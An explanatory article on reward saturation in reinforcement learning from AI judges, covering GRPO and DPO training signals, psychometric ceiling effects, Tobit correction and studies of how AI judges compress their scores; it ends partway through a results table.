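# Reward saturation and ceiling effects in reinforcement learning from AI judges

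## How an AI judge's score becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning from AI judges, a language model is trained using the grades that a second language model gives its responses. Reward saturation is one way this method can fail. The grades cluster at or near the top of the scale, so good and better responses receive the same grade, and the training has little information about which to favor. Teachers and psychologists call the same problem the ceiling effect when a test is too easy for the people who take it. The steps that lead from a grade to a change in the model explain why identical grades do such damage.

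### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy, and the model that grades its responses is called the judge. Each round of training begins with a prompt, such as a list of a patient's symptoms and a request for the likely diagnosis. The policy writes several responses, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. The judge grades every response. Software converts each grade into a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make highly rewarded responses more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely. The next round uses the updated policy.

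Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, ran this loop on two sets of roughly 20,000 prompts each, one medical and one scientific. The policy, Alibaba's small open model Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and gpt-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, judged them.

Some tasks don't need a judge. A program can check a sum against the known answer or run code against test cases, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) credits recent gains in mathematics and coding to these deterministic checks. No such check exists for medical advice, summaries or translations. People can grade these, but human grading is slow and costs money. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimated that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. The cheaper labels also worked about as well. Human evaluators compared summaries from a baseline model, trained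 on example summaries, with summaries from versions trained further by reinforcement learning. They preferred the version trained on AI feedback to the baseline 71% of the time and the version trained on human feedback 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Large laboratories now combine AI judges with other sources of reward. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes using rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify and a language-model judge with written criteria for the rest. The judge is the policy itself, and reinforcement learning trains it to answer and to judge at the same time. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a mixture of fixed rules, conventional reward models and language-model judges. It reports that the judges were harder to exploit than conventional reward models but gave more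 variable scores.

### What the judge puts out

A judge's simplest output is a single score. In an experiment in *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026), the judge received the prompt, one response and a reference answer, and returned a whole number from 1 to 10, which the software rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. This method allows only ten distinct scores. Lee and colleagues got finer scores from the same 1-to-10 scale by averaging the ten numbers, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. If the judge assigns 60% to 8 and 40% to 9, the score is 8.4.

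A rubric breaks the grade into parts. It is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight, and the judge decides for each criterion whether the response meets it. The judge prompt in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) asks for exactly this: true or false for every criterion, with one sentence of reasons. The reward is the weight of the criteria that the response meets, divided by the total weight:

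$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise.

In a medical example from *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the response should name the correct diagnosis, recognise that the condition is an emergency and, less importantly, mention the typical treatment. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0 and optional ones 0.3. With those weights, a response that names the diagnosis and the treatment but misses the emergency earns 1.3 out of 2.3, or about 0.57. Some rubrics also list faults to avoid. The health rubrics in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) give these faults negative weights, so a response that commits one loses points.

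A judge can also combine the two kinds of output. Gunjal and colleagues gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one score from 1 to 10, so the developer doesn't have to choose exact numerical weights. This variant did best in their tests, with a relative gain of up to 31% over a plain 1–10 score on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations. The size of that gain should be treated with some caution because HealthBench also uses rubrics for grading, and gpt-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing.

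In pointwise scoring, the judge gives one response a score or a rubric verdict without seeing the others. In comparative scoring, the judge receives several responses at once, usually two, and picks the better one. The judge in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) receives a prompt, two responses and a rubric, writes out its reasoning and then chooses a response. Lee and colleagues again used probabilities, so their judge could favour one response by 60 to 40 instead of simply picking a winner. They also ran every comparison twice, swapping the order of the responses, and averaged the results, because order alone can sway a judge, especially a small one.

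### From scores to advantages

A raw reward does not yet tell the algorithm whether to make a response likelier. Is a 6 good? That depends on what else the policy could have written. Older methods trained a separate network to estimate the reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper solution, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses the other responses to the same prompt as the yardstick. These responses form a group, and each one's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

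$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If the judge scores a group of four responses 2, 6, 6 and 10, the mean is 6. The squared distances from the mean are 16, 0, 0 and 16, which average 8, so the standard deviation is the square root of 8, about 2.83.

| Response | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −4 | −1.41 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
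| C | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 10 | +4 | +1.41 |

The update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response the same advantage, so the update raises the probability of each token in D at its position and lowers the probability of each token in A. B and C don't directly change any probabilities. GRPO also keeps the steps small by limiting how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability and, optionally, by penalizing drift from an earlier version of the model.

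The same score can make a response more or less likely, depending on the other scores in its group. In a group scored 2, 2, 2 and 6, the 6 has an advantage of +1.73, and the policy learns to write more like it. In a group scored 6, 10, 10 and 10, the 6 has an advantage of −1.73. Rescaling the 1–10 scores to run from 0 to 1 doesn't change these advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the differences. This becomes a problem when the differences are small to begin with, because dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges them.

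Group sizes vary. DeepSeekMath used 64 responses per question. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* reports eight responses to each of 120 prompts per batch, for a total of 960 graded responses.

### From scores to preference pairs

Developers can also turn the judge's output into pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response. A comparative judge produces these pairs directly, while a scoring judge's pairs are formed by preferring the response with the higher score. *HRLAIF* (2024) combines the two approaches. Its judge compares two responses and scores each, then does so again with the order swapped, and the response with the higher average score is preferred. The group scored 2, 6, 6 and 10 contains six possible pairs. Five have a winner, but the two sixes tie, so that pair provides no preference to train on. The pairs usually don't record the size of the difference either, so 10 against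 2 and 10 against 6 produce the same kind of record.

To learn from pairs, an algorithm needs a rule that connects preferences with rewards. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians developed for ranking competitors from the results of paired contests. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r$ and that the chance of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

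Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response wins about 73% of the time if its reward is 1 point higher than the other's, and about 88% if it is 2 points higher.

One use of the formula is to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible under the formula. The reward model then supplies the reward in place of the judge. Lee and colleagues note that the reward model learns from responses written by the original policy, so it becomes less accurate as the policy changes. When they used the judge's 1–10 score directly as the reward instead, human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy trained with a reward model built with the same small judge.

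Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed both the reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. Their method, DPO, starts from a known result about a policy that maximises reward while paying a penalty for departing from a fixed reference model. For the best such policy $\pi$, the reward of a response can be read off from how much likelier the policy makes it than the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does:

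$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The extra term would take a great deal of computation, but it cancels because Bradley-Terry subtracts one reward from the other. The resulting formula for the probability of each preference contains only the policy and the reference model, so ordinary gradient descent can fit the policy to the pairs. Each step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the step is larger when the policy's implied rewards rank the two in the wrong order.

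DPO remains in wide use, and *TLRS-DPO* (2026) calls it the foundation of modern preference alignment methods. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists some systems that use rubric scores as rewards in GRPO and others that convert the scores into preferences for DPO.

### Only differences within a prompt count

Because the formulas for GRPO and DPO both use subtraction, adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the training signal. In GRPO, if a judge adds two points to every response, the group's mean also rises by two and the advantages stay the same. Rafailov and colleagues state the general result for preference pairs, which is that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. A judge can therefore score far too generously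 and still train a policy well, as long as the scale has room for the extra points.

A judge's scores can correlate fairly well with those of human experts across many prompts and still be useless for training. Suppose the responses to an easy prompt deserve 9 on average and the responses to a hard prompt deserve 4, with real differences in quality within each group. A judge that gives every response to the easy prompt a 9 and every response to the hard prompt a 4 gets both averages exactly right. But because the scores within each group are identical, no response scores above or below its group's average, and no pair has a winner.

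Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) applied this distinction to machine translation in *GRRM*. They considered pointwise scoring against a human reference translation reliable for measuring the average quality of whole translation systems, and kept it for that purpose. They replaced it as the reward for GRPO because it was poor at ranking candidate translations of a single sentence. Rubrics have the same weakness when the responses are strong. Zhang and colleagues observe that an excellent response and a merely great one can easily tie because both meet every criterion.

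Developers can count how often a reward separates the responses in a group. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports such a count for a policy that learned to rewrite search queries. Rewards differed within 44% of groups when the reward had several components, but within only 6.5% when it was pass-or-fail. In the other 93.5% of pass-or-fail groups, every response had the same reward, so GRPO got no training signal from them, however accurate the verdicts were.

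## What a ceiling effect is

Identical rewards stop a policy from learning, whatever produced them, but the remedy depends on the cause. Teachers, psychologists and survey researchers have for decades studied scores that bunch at the top of a scale, and the definitions and most of the statistics come from their work.

### A test that is too easy

A ceiling effect is a loss of measurable differences that happens when the true values lie at or beyond the top of what a test can record. Suppose a teacher sets a class 20 simple sums. Ana could do much harder ones and Ben has only just mastered these, but both get all 20 right. They get the same mark because the test has no question that Ana can answer and Ben can't.

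Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, state the idea formally. Let $y^*$ be the mark a pupil would earn on a test with enough room at the top, and let $b$ be the highest mark available. The recorded mark is the smaller of the two:

$$y = \min(y^*, b)$$

If Ana's true value is 27 and Ben's is 21, both get a mark of 20. Statisticians call this censoring. From a mark of 20, we know only that the true value is at least 20, not how far above 20 it is. Similarly, when a patient is still alive at the end of a five-year study, medical researchers know only that the patient survived for at least five years. A test that is too hard has the opposite problem, a floor effect, in which many people get the lowest mark.

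Lord (1954), in *A Survey of Actual Test-Score Distributions With Respect to Skewness and Kurtosis*, examined 48 aptitude and achievement tests and found that the easier ones tended to have negatively skewed scores, with most people towards the top and a tail of lower marks. Ceiling effects are common even in laboratory research. Wang and Li cite a review that found them in at least a quarter of the memory tasks using lists of 9 to 15 words and at least half of those using word pairs.

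Researchers often use a cut-off to decide when a ceiling effect matters. *Psychometric properties and measurement invariance across gender*, a study of a smartphone addiction questionnaire, counts the effect as significant if more than 15% of people get the highest possible score, and severe if more than 25% do. These cut-offs are conventions, and the harm depends on what the scores are for. In most of the 17 countries in *Measuring Comprehensive, General Health Literacy in the General Adult Population*, about a quarter of respondents scored at or close to the maximum of 100. The scores could still identify people with low health literacy, because the ceiling didn't affect scores at the bottom, but they could not pick out the most knowledgeable respondents.

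The formula describes a hard stop, but differences can also shrink gradually as scores approach the top. *Robustness of statistical methods* (Šimkovic and Träuble, 2019) models this kind of ceiling with functions such as the logit, which converts a proportion $x$ into $\log(x/(1-x))$. A one-unit improvement on the logit scale raises a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 96% only to 98.5%. The better performance still has the higher score, so a sufficiently fine scale preserves the order. But if the marker rounds to the nearest 10%, both 96% and 98.5% become 100%.

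### Four causes of bunched high scores

A marker gives five essays 8, 9, 10, 10 and 10 out of 10. Each row of the table shows a different set of true values that would produce these marks.

| Cause | True quality of the five essays | What the marking does |
|---|---|---|
| The best essays are equally good | 8, 9, 10, 10, 10 | Records each value correctly |
| The scale ends too early | 8, 9, 10, 12, 15 | Cuts everything above 10 down to 10 |
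| The rater is lenient | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | Adds 3 points, then stops at 10 |
| The scale has too few steps | 8.1, 9.2, 9.6, 9.8, 10 | Rounds to the nearest whole number |

The histogram of marks is the same in all four cases. When the top essays are equally good, the tie is correct. In the other cases, the top essays differ in quality but receive the same mark.

**Equally good responses.** Some tasks have a natural limit. A child and a professor who both recite the alphabet without a mistake have done equally well, and a longer scale wouldn't separate them. Wang and Li likewise distinguish a ceiling from a performance asymptote, the best result a person can achieve on a task. Unlike a score at a ceiling, which understates the true value, a score at the asymptote is accurate.

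The Barthel Index measures how independently a patient manages everyday activities such as eating and walking. *The NHV Rehabilitation Services Program Improves Long-Term Physical Functioning* used it to follow survivors of the 2008 Sichuan earthquake. Four of the amputees already had the maximum score at the start, so the index could not show any later improvement in them. Groups that started with higher scores also had less room to improve on the scale, which biased a simple comparison of gains towards those that started lower.

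Managers rate employees more generously when the ratings have consequences. *Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) combined 22 studies, with 57,775 ratings in total, that compared ratings meant for decisions such as pay and promotion with ratings meant for research or staff development. Ratings meant for decisions were higher by an average of 0.32 standard deviations after correcting for noise in the ratings, and 0.25 before. The corrected gap was 0.41 in real workplaces and 0.09 in laboratories, although the laboratory figure comes from six studies. Jawahar and Williams suggest that managers inflate ratings to avoid giving bad news, to secure a raise for someone or to motivate a poor performer.

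A shift of that size noticeably increases the share of people in the top grade. Suppose performance follows a normal distribution and strict rating would put 20% of employees in the highest grade. Adding 0.32 standard deviations to everyone's rating raises that to 30%. The grade no longer distinguishes the additional employees from the best ones.

A scale can have too few levels to show differences in performance. Government Executive's *Rah-Rah Ratings* (2003) reports that 39% of US federal employees were under a pass-or-fail appraisal system in 2001. Critics objected that it could not separate mediocre performers from excellent ones. Strict managers don't solve this problem, because everyone who passes gets the same rating. About 46% of employees were under a five-level system, which allows finer distinctions, but extra levels add little if managers rarely use them. In the published breakdown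 of ratings, the top category held 43.2% and the bottom two combined held 0.5%.

The high ratings in the federal system could reflect generous managers, as critics claimed, an unusually capable workforce, or a top category that covers too wide a range. The percentages alone can't show which. *Ceiling Effects in Satisfaction-Based Survey Items* (Virijai, Prima and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in a survey of 348 trainee science teachers in Indonesia. About half of the answers on satisfaction with teaching were at the top of a four-point scale. An earlier analysis of the survey had found uniformly favourable views but could not establish whether the teaching was good or the questions failed to separate the answers.

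Researchers need evidence besides the scores to tell the causes apart. In *Reputation in the Long-Run*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2017) found such evidence in an online marketplace where feedback scores had risen until many were at the maximum. More satisfied customers accounted for some of the rise, but they attribute at least 35–45% of it to lower standards. A change in the feedback system supported their account. Raters were candid while their feedback was private, and scores began to inflate once it became public. In their model, raters have a reason to avoid giving bad feedback, and future trading partners decide what counts as bad. As high scores become normal, a good score starts to look bad, which gives raters a reason to give even higher scores.

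### How compression lowers reliability

Classical test theory gives a way to calculate what a test loses when its scores bunch together. It treats each recorded score as the sum of a true score and an error. The true score is the average a person would get if they could take the test endlessly without learning from it or tiring. The error covers everything that varies from one attempt to the next, such as a lucky guess or a marker's mood. Reliability is the share of the variance in recorded scores that comes from true scores:

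$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{true variance}}{\text{true variance} + \text{error variance}}$$

With a true variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.25, reliability is 1 / 1.25, or 0.80. If the scorer gives people of different ability similar scores, so that the true variance falls to 0.1 while the error variance stays at 0.25, reliability falls to 0.1 / 0.35, or 0.29. Most of the remaining variation is then noise.

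The compression also makes rankings less reliable. If two people's true scores are one standard deviation apart and the errors are normally distributed, the better person gets the higher recorded score about 92% of the time before the compression and about 67% of the time afterwards. Chance alone would give 50%.

A test's reliability depends partly on who takes it. A spelling test that ranks a whole school well may rank the school's ten best spellers badly, because their true scores differ so little. Several responses from one policy to the same prompt can be similarly close in quality.

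The calculation also assumes that the error stays constant, and a hard ceiling can break this assumption. Ana would get 20 out of 20 on every attempt at the easy sums, so her marks contain no error. If the whole class is like Ana, both variances are zero and the formula has no answer. Repeating the test and checking whether the marks agree won't reveal a ceiling, because a ceiling itself produces perfect agreement. In this theory, Ana's "true score" is her average mark on this particular test. That is 20, below the true value of 27 in the censoring formula, so it doesn't reflect her full ability. Item response theory, a later framework, allows a test's precision to vary with ability.

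### What ceilings do to research findings

A ceiling can hide a real improvement. Wang and Li measured the effect by simulating tests taken before and after some event, with a known change between them. They created 128 combinations of conditions, ran each one 1,000 times and then compared the two averages with an ordinary t-test, which took every top score at face value. The ceiling was low enough to catch 10%, 20% or 30% of people on the earlier test. In simulations with 100 people, related scores and a medium-sized improvement, the t-test underestimated the improvement by these amounts:

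| Share at the ceiling on the earlier test | Same spread on both tests | Spread 1.5 times wider on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 44% |
| 20% | 28% | 61% |
| 30% | 39% | 72% |

A ceiling can also make an average appear to change when it hasn't. Wang and Li ran simulations in which the true average stayed the same but the spread widened. A wider spread puts more people above the ceiling, and further above it, so the cap lowers the later average more and it appears to fall. With 100 people, the t-test falsely detected a change in 18% of simulations when 10% of people were at the ceiling in the earlier measurement, and in 46% when 30% were. The false alarm rate should have been 5%. With 500 people and 30% at the ceiling, it was 99%, because the larger sample estimated the wrong average more precisely.

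These errors matter because many researchers don't correct for ceilings. Wang and Li cite a review in which more than 57% of the psychology and education articles that used t-tests treated ceiling scores as true scores.

Some conclusions hold up despite a ceiling. Schools sometimes judge teachers by their value added, an estimate of how much more their pupils' scores rise than expected. A ceiling could penalise teachers with strong classes, since a pupil who already has full marks can't show any progress. Koedel and Betts (2010), in *Value Added to What?*, found that the estimates changed very little over a wide range of ceilings. They changed substantially only when the ceilings approached those of minimum-competency tests, which check whether pupils have reached a basic standard. One likely reason is that each estimate averages over many pupils, and those below the ceiling can still show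 their progress. Averaging doesn't help when measuring the progress of a single pupil who already has full marks.

Researchers can disagree over whether a ceiling explains a result even when they have all the data. Šimkovic and Träuble describe a dispute over a 2008 experiment by Schnall, in which people who had first seen words about cleanliness judged moral wrongs less harshly. A replication found no difference. Schnall replied that many participants in both groups had given the maximum rating, which left no room for a difference to appear. Other researchers tested this explanation by removing the extreme ratings and by using a model designed for censored data, but neither brought the effect back. In a simulation, the replication had an estimated 70–84% chance of detecting an effect of the original size despite the ceiling. This evidence counts against Schnall's explanation but doesn't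 rule it out, and the researchers never agreed on how to measure a ceiling's impact.

### What a statistical correction can recover

The model for censored data in that dispute was the Tobit model, named after the economist James Tobin, who introduced it in the journal *Econometrica* in 1958. Amemiya's *Tobit Models* explains that Tobin studied household spending on durable goods, which has a floor because it can't fall below zero.

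For a test with a ceiling, the model assumes that true values follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. It then searches for the values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ that make the recorded scores most probable. A score below the ceiling enters the calculation as an exact value. A score at the ceiling enters only as the probability that a true value is at least $b$:

$$L_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{\sigma}\,\phi\!\left(\dfrac{y_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right) & \text{if } y_i < b \\[2ex] 1-\Phi\!\left(\dfrac{b-\mu}{\sigma}\right) & \text{if } y_i = b \end{cases}$$

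Here $\phi$ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point, and $\Phi$ is the area under the curve to the left of that point.

A rough version of the calculation uses only the median and the share of full marks. Suppose half of a large class scores below 18 out of 20 and 31% get full marks. In a normal distribution the median is also the mean, so the mean true value is 18. A normal distribution has 31% of its values more than half a standard deviation above the mean, so the 2 marks between 18 and 20 are half a standard deviation, and the standard deviation is 4. The average recorded mark would be 17.2, so the correction restores the 0.8 marks that the ceiling removed. The full model makes the same estimates using every score.

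In Wang and Li's simulations, one version of the Tobit model kept the average error in the estimated improvement within about 3%, while the ordinary t-test was wrong by up to 73%. The simulations favoured Tobit because their true values followed the normal distribution that the model assumes. Wang and Li also applied the model to data from 96 young adults who tried to recall lists of 12 words. A third recalled all 12 on the earlier occasion and 42% on the later one. The estimated average gain was 0.18 words without the Tobit correction (p = 0.094) and 0.38 words with it (p = 0.045, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance).

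Correcting for a ceiling effect can also change the estimated strength of a relationship. *Mood changes of children and adolescents in dance classes* analysed 4,059 ratings of mood after class, of which 28.8% were at the top of a seven-point scale. The estimated effect of a student's mood before class rose from 0.28 in a standard model to 0.63 in a Tobit model. The two models also handled repeated ratings from the same student differently, which may explain some of the increase.

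The Tobit model works only if its assumptions about the missing part of the scale are right. It assumes that people with top scores differ in ways the scale is too short to record. If they are in fact equal, the model estimates differences that don't exist. If a lenient rater has added 3 points to every score, the model estimates the inflated values without correcting them. *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects* tested Tobit models on simulated health questionnaires and found that they recovered the right effects only under specific assumptions. It recommends using a questionnaire without a ceiling where possible, because "design trumps analysis in most scenarios".

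Even when every assumption holds, the correction can't rank Ana above Ben. In the class with a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of 4, the pupils with full marks have an average true value of about 22.6. This is the model's best estimate for both Ana and Ben, because the only information about each pupil in the formula is that their true value is at least 20. Ranking them would require knowing who would have earned the missing marks, whereas the class average depends only on the total. Last year's marks could lead to different predictions for the two pupils, but the ranking would then come from those marks.

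The same limit applies to a group of responses in training. If a judge gives three of them 10 out of 10, a Tobit correction could replace each 10 with the same larger number, but the three responses would still have identical advantages.

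## How strongly AI judges compress their scores

Checking whether an AI judge's high scores are deserved requires evidence beyond the scores. Mathematics provides such evidence, because experts can establish whether a solution is correct.

### Scores for proofs, chat answers and summaries

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected 70 research-level problems from mathematics faculty. Each problem came with one expert solution and nine written by language models, of which human reviewers had confirmed that four were correct and five were wrong. Four judges scored every solution from 1 to 10, using a prompt that reserved 10 for a complete and rigorous answer and 1 or 2 for one with major flaws. Half of the solutions were wrong, so accurate scores would have covered much of the scale.

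Two judges from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, used a broad part of the scale. Two judges from Alibaba, Qwen3-30B and especially Qwen3-235B, gave most of their scores near 10. The prompt and the solutions were the same, so the difference came from the judges. Both Qwen judges also scored 53% of the wrong solutions above the average for their problem. This can easily happen near a ceiling, because a few low scores pull the average below most of the others. In a GRPO group, those wrong solutions would all have had a positive advantage.

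The scores ranked solutions better than their crowding suggests. Son and colleagues judged each solution 64 times and averaged the scores. Given one correct and one wrong solution to the same problem, Qwen3-235B's average was higher for the correct one 69.5% of the time, counting a tie as half, against 71.4% for GPT-OSS-120B. Averaging helps because a solution that gets a 10 in 60 of 64 judgements ranks above one that gets a 10 in 50. Training with only one judgement per response doesn't capture that difference.

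Son and colleagues also tried two other prompts, one with a 0–7 scale for grading proofs and one that asked only whether the solution was correct. The scores changed, but the solutions stayed in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.91 and 0.96. They tested only the GPT-OSS judges, which weren't saturated to begin with, so the test doesn't show whether a different prompt would lower the Qwen scores from the ceiling.

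High scores are also common for everyday chat responses. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges each score a preferred and a rejected response to 5,000 prompts, one response at a time. The preferred responses often averaged above 8 on a 1–10 scale, and some judges gave the rejected ones an average between 7 and 8.

The study compared the judges' scores with GPT-4's preferences, counting ties first as failures and then as successes. The difference between the two agreement rates is the tie rate. On a 1–5 scale, it ranged from 42.5% for Llama 3 70B to 69% for InternLM2.5 20B. On a 1–10 scale, every judge tied less often, but the rates still ranged from 23% to 48%.

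In summarization, developers often use judges to choose between whole models, and there the averages can be almost identical. Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving What Matters*, had eight models summarize 445 contracts and a judge score the summaries on four qualities, from 0 to 1. These are the gaps between the highest and lowest model averages:

| Quality | Gap between best and worst model |
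|---|---|
| Freedom from invented content | 0.002 |
| Understandability | 0.025 |
| Faithfulness to the source | 0.057 |
| Completeness | 0.182 |

The pattern held on three public collections of long documents. Five models averaged between 9.97 and 10 out of 10 for avoiding invented content, and their overall scores were within 0.41 of each other on each collection. In a separate test with three models and ten languages, all the averages for avoiding invented content fell between 9.95 and 10.

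These figures are harder to interpret than the mathematics scores because nobody established how good the summaries were. Modern models may really invent very little when they summarize a contract. Averages also can't show how often two summaries of the same contract tied, since models that make different mistakes can have the same average. Fahimi and colleagues did find differences in content when they had a model list the important entities in each contract, such as people and organizations, along with their attributes. The summaries preserved between 14% and 46% of these attributes, depending on the model. The same models ranked best and worst on this measure and on the judge's completeness scores, so the judge detected at least some of the differences. But Fahimi and colleagues didn't check either measure against human preferences.

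A judge that gives summaries near-perfect scores can also give low ones. When the models had to compress several related documents into 100 words, their scores for avoiding invented content fell by about 5 points out of 10. Fahimi and colleagues attribute the drop to the judge wrongly treating omissions forced by the word limit as invented content.

### How much of the scale a judge uses

A finer scale may reduce ties less than expected, because AI judges can leave most of its values unused. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) tested three judges on 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts, using instructions that differed only in the form of the answer. On the 0–100 scale, the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible values, and 75% to 99.6% of their scores were multiples of five.

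Counting the values a judge uses still exaggerates how fine its scores are, because a value that appears twice counts as much as one that appears thousands of times. Gondara and colleagues therefore calculated the effective number of levels. If $p_k$ is the share of all responses that receive score $k$, then

$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2}$$

The sum in the denominator is the probability that two randomly chosen responses have the same score. A judge that gives half the responses an 8 and half a 9 has a $D$ of 2. If it gives 90% an 8 and 10% a 9, the sum is 0.82 and $D$ is 1.2.

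| Form of the answer | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for the top score |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% |
| 1 to 5 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% |
| 0 to 100 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% |

The 0–100 scale has about 20 times as many values as the 1–5 scale but gave only two to three times as many effective levels. It reduced ties for first place, but they remained in more than 40% of prompts, each with about four responses.

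Gondara and colleagues conclude that the form of the judge's answer determines the number of ties almost regardless of the judge, as it accounted for 97% of the variation in tie probability across their tests. Part of this is arithmetic, since a judge with two options can't have a tie probability below 50%. Their three judges are also too few to show how much judges can differ. The 12 in Girrbach and colleagues' experiment varied widely on a single scale, and so did the four that scored mathematics.

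Some AI judges use only a few of the scores available, even on a short scale. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded essays from the Thai bar exam on a scale with half-point steps. In the 15 cases used to compare graders, it gave only two scores, 3.5 and 7.5. Its written reasons were coherent legal analyses of the right length, so the compression affected only the grades, which were close to pass or fail.

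### What the scores leave out

A judge may give two responses the same score even though it can tell them apart. Asking it a different question might then reveal the difference, but no change to the scale will help if the judge can't tell the responses apart. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested whether a different question helps by having the same judge score responses separately and then compare them directly.

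The main experiment used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses of broadly similar quality, three from Llama 3.3 70B and one from the larger Llama 405B. GPT-5 scored each response on its own from 0 to 100. The dataset already had a reference quality score for every response. Landesberg used these scores as the standard but noted that they are only a proxy for true quality.

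Across all responses, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. Landesberg then subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores, which leaves only the differences between responses to the same prompt. The correlation fell to 0.27.

The overall figure is higher because most of the variation lay between prompts: 74% of it in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Only the remaining 26% and 19% concerned which response to a prompt was better. The contribution of these differences to the overall correlation is

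$$0.27 \times \sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19} \approx 0.06$$

About 0.41 of the 0.47 therefore came from agreement about which prompts had better responses on average. GRPO subtracts that part before it calculates the advantages.

GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct values, and 66.5% of pairs of responses to the same prompt had identical scores, compared with 16.1% in the reference scores. The small number of values, which Landesberg considers the main cause of the ties, can't fully explain them. In a simulation that held the judge's noise constant, cutting a continuous scale to 20 steps reduced the benefit of choosing by score only slightly, while cutting it to five reduced it a lot. If GPT-5 had used 20 values evenly, two unrelated responses would also have tied only 5% of the time. GPT-5 must have been giving responses to the same prompt similar scores, which rounding then made equal.

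To measure the cost, Landesberg supposed that a developer generates four responses, shows the user the one with the highest score and breaks ties at random. The measure, called recovery, is the share of the possible gain over a random choice that the judge achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's choice} - \text{quality of a random choice}}{\text{quality of the best response} - \text{quality of a random choice}}$$

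Each quality is an average over all prompts. A recovery of 0% means the judge is no better than chance, and 100% means it always picks the best response. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%, and it picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

If the scores are continuous and normally distributed, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. Let $S$ be a response's score and $\rho$ the correlation between score and true quality, both measured in standard deviations from the prompt's average. A response with score $S$ has an expected quality of $\rho S$, so the expected quality of the top-scoring response is $\rho$ times its score. Since score and quality have the same distribution, this is on average $\rho$ times the quality of the best response. A random choice has an expected quality of zero, so recovery is $\rho$. A correlation of 0.27 therefore predicts 27% recovery,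 somewhat more than the 21% GPT-5 achieved. Ties are one likely reason for the shortfall, and they probably also lowered the correlation itself.

Landesberg then gave GPT-5 7,000 pairs of responses and asked which was better, telling it to declare a tie only if the two were truly indistinguishable. The tie rate fell from 59.8% with separate scores to 3.9%, and recovery, now for a choice between two responses, rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores had tied although the reference scores favoured one response. GPT-5 now chose a winner in almost all of these and was right 78.5% of the time. It was right 66.3% of the time when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart.

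The rise to 61.2% overstates what a developer should expect. The 7,000 pairs included 500 controls in which one response was deliberately bad, and these easy cases raise the recovery. Results for choices among four responses were mixed:

| Test | Judge | Sample | Recovery, scored separately | Recovery, compared directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of two | GPT-5 | 7,000 pairs | 21.1% | 61.2% |
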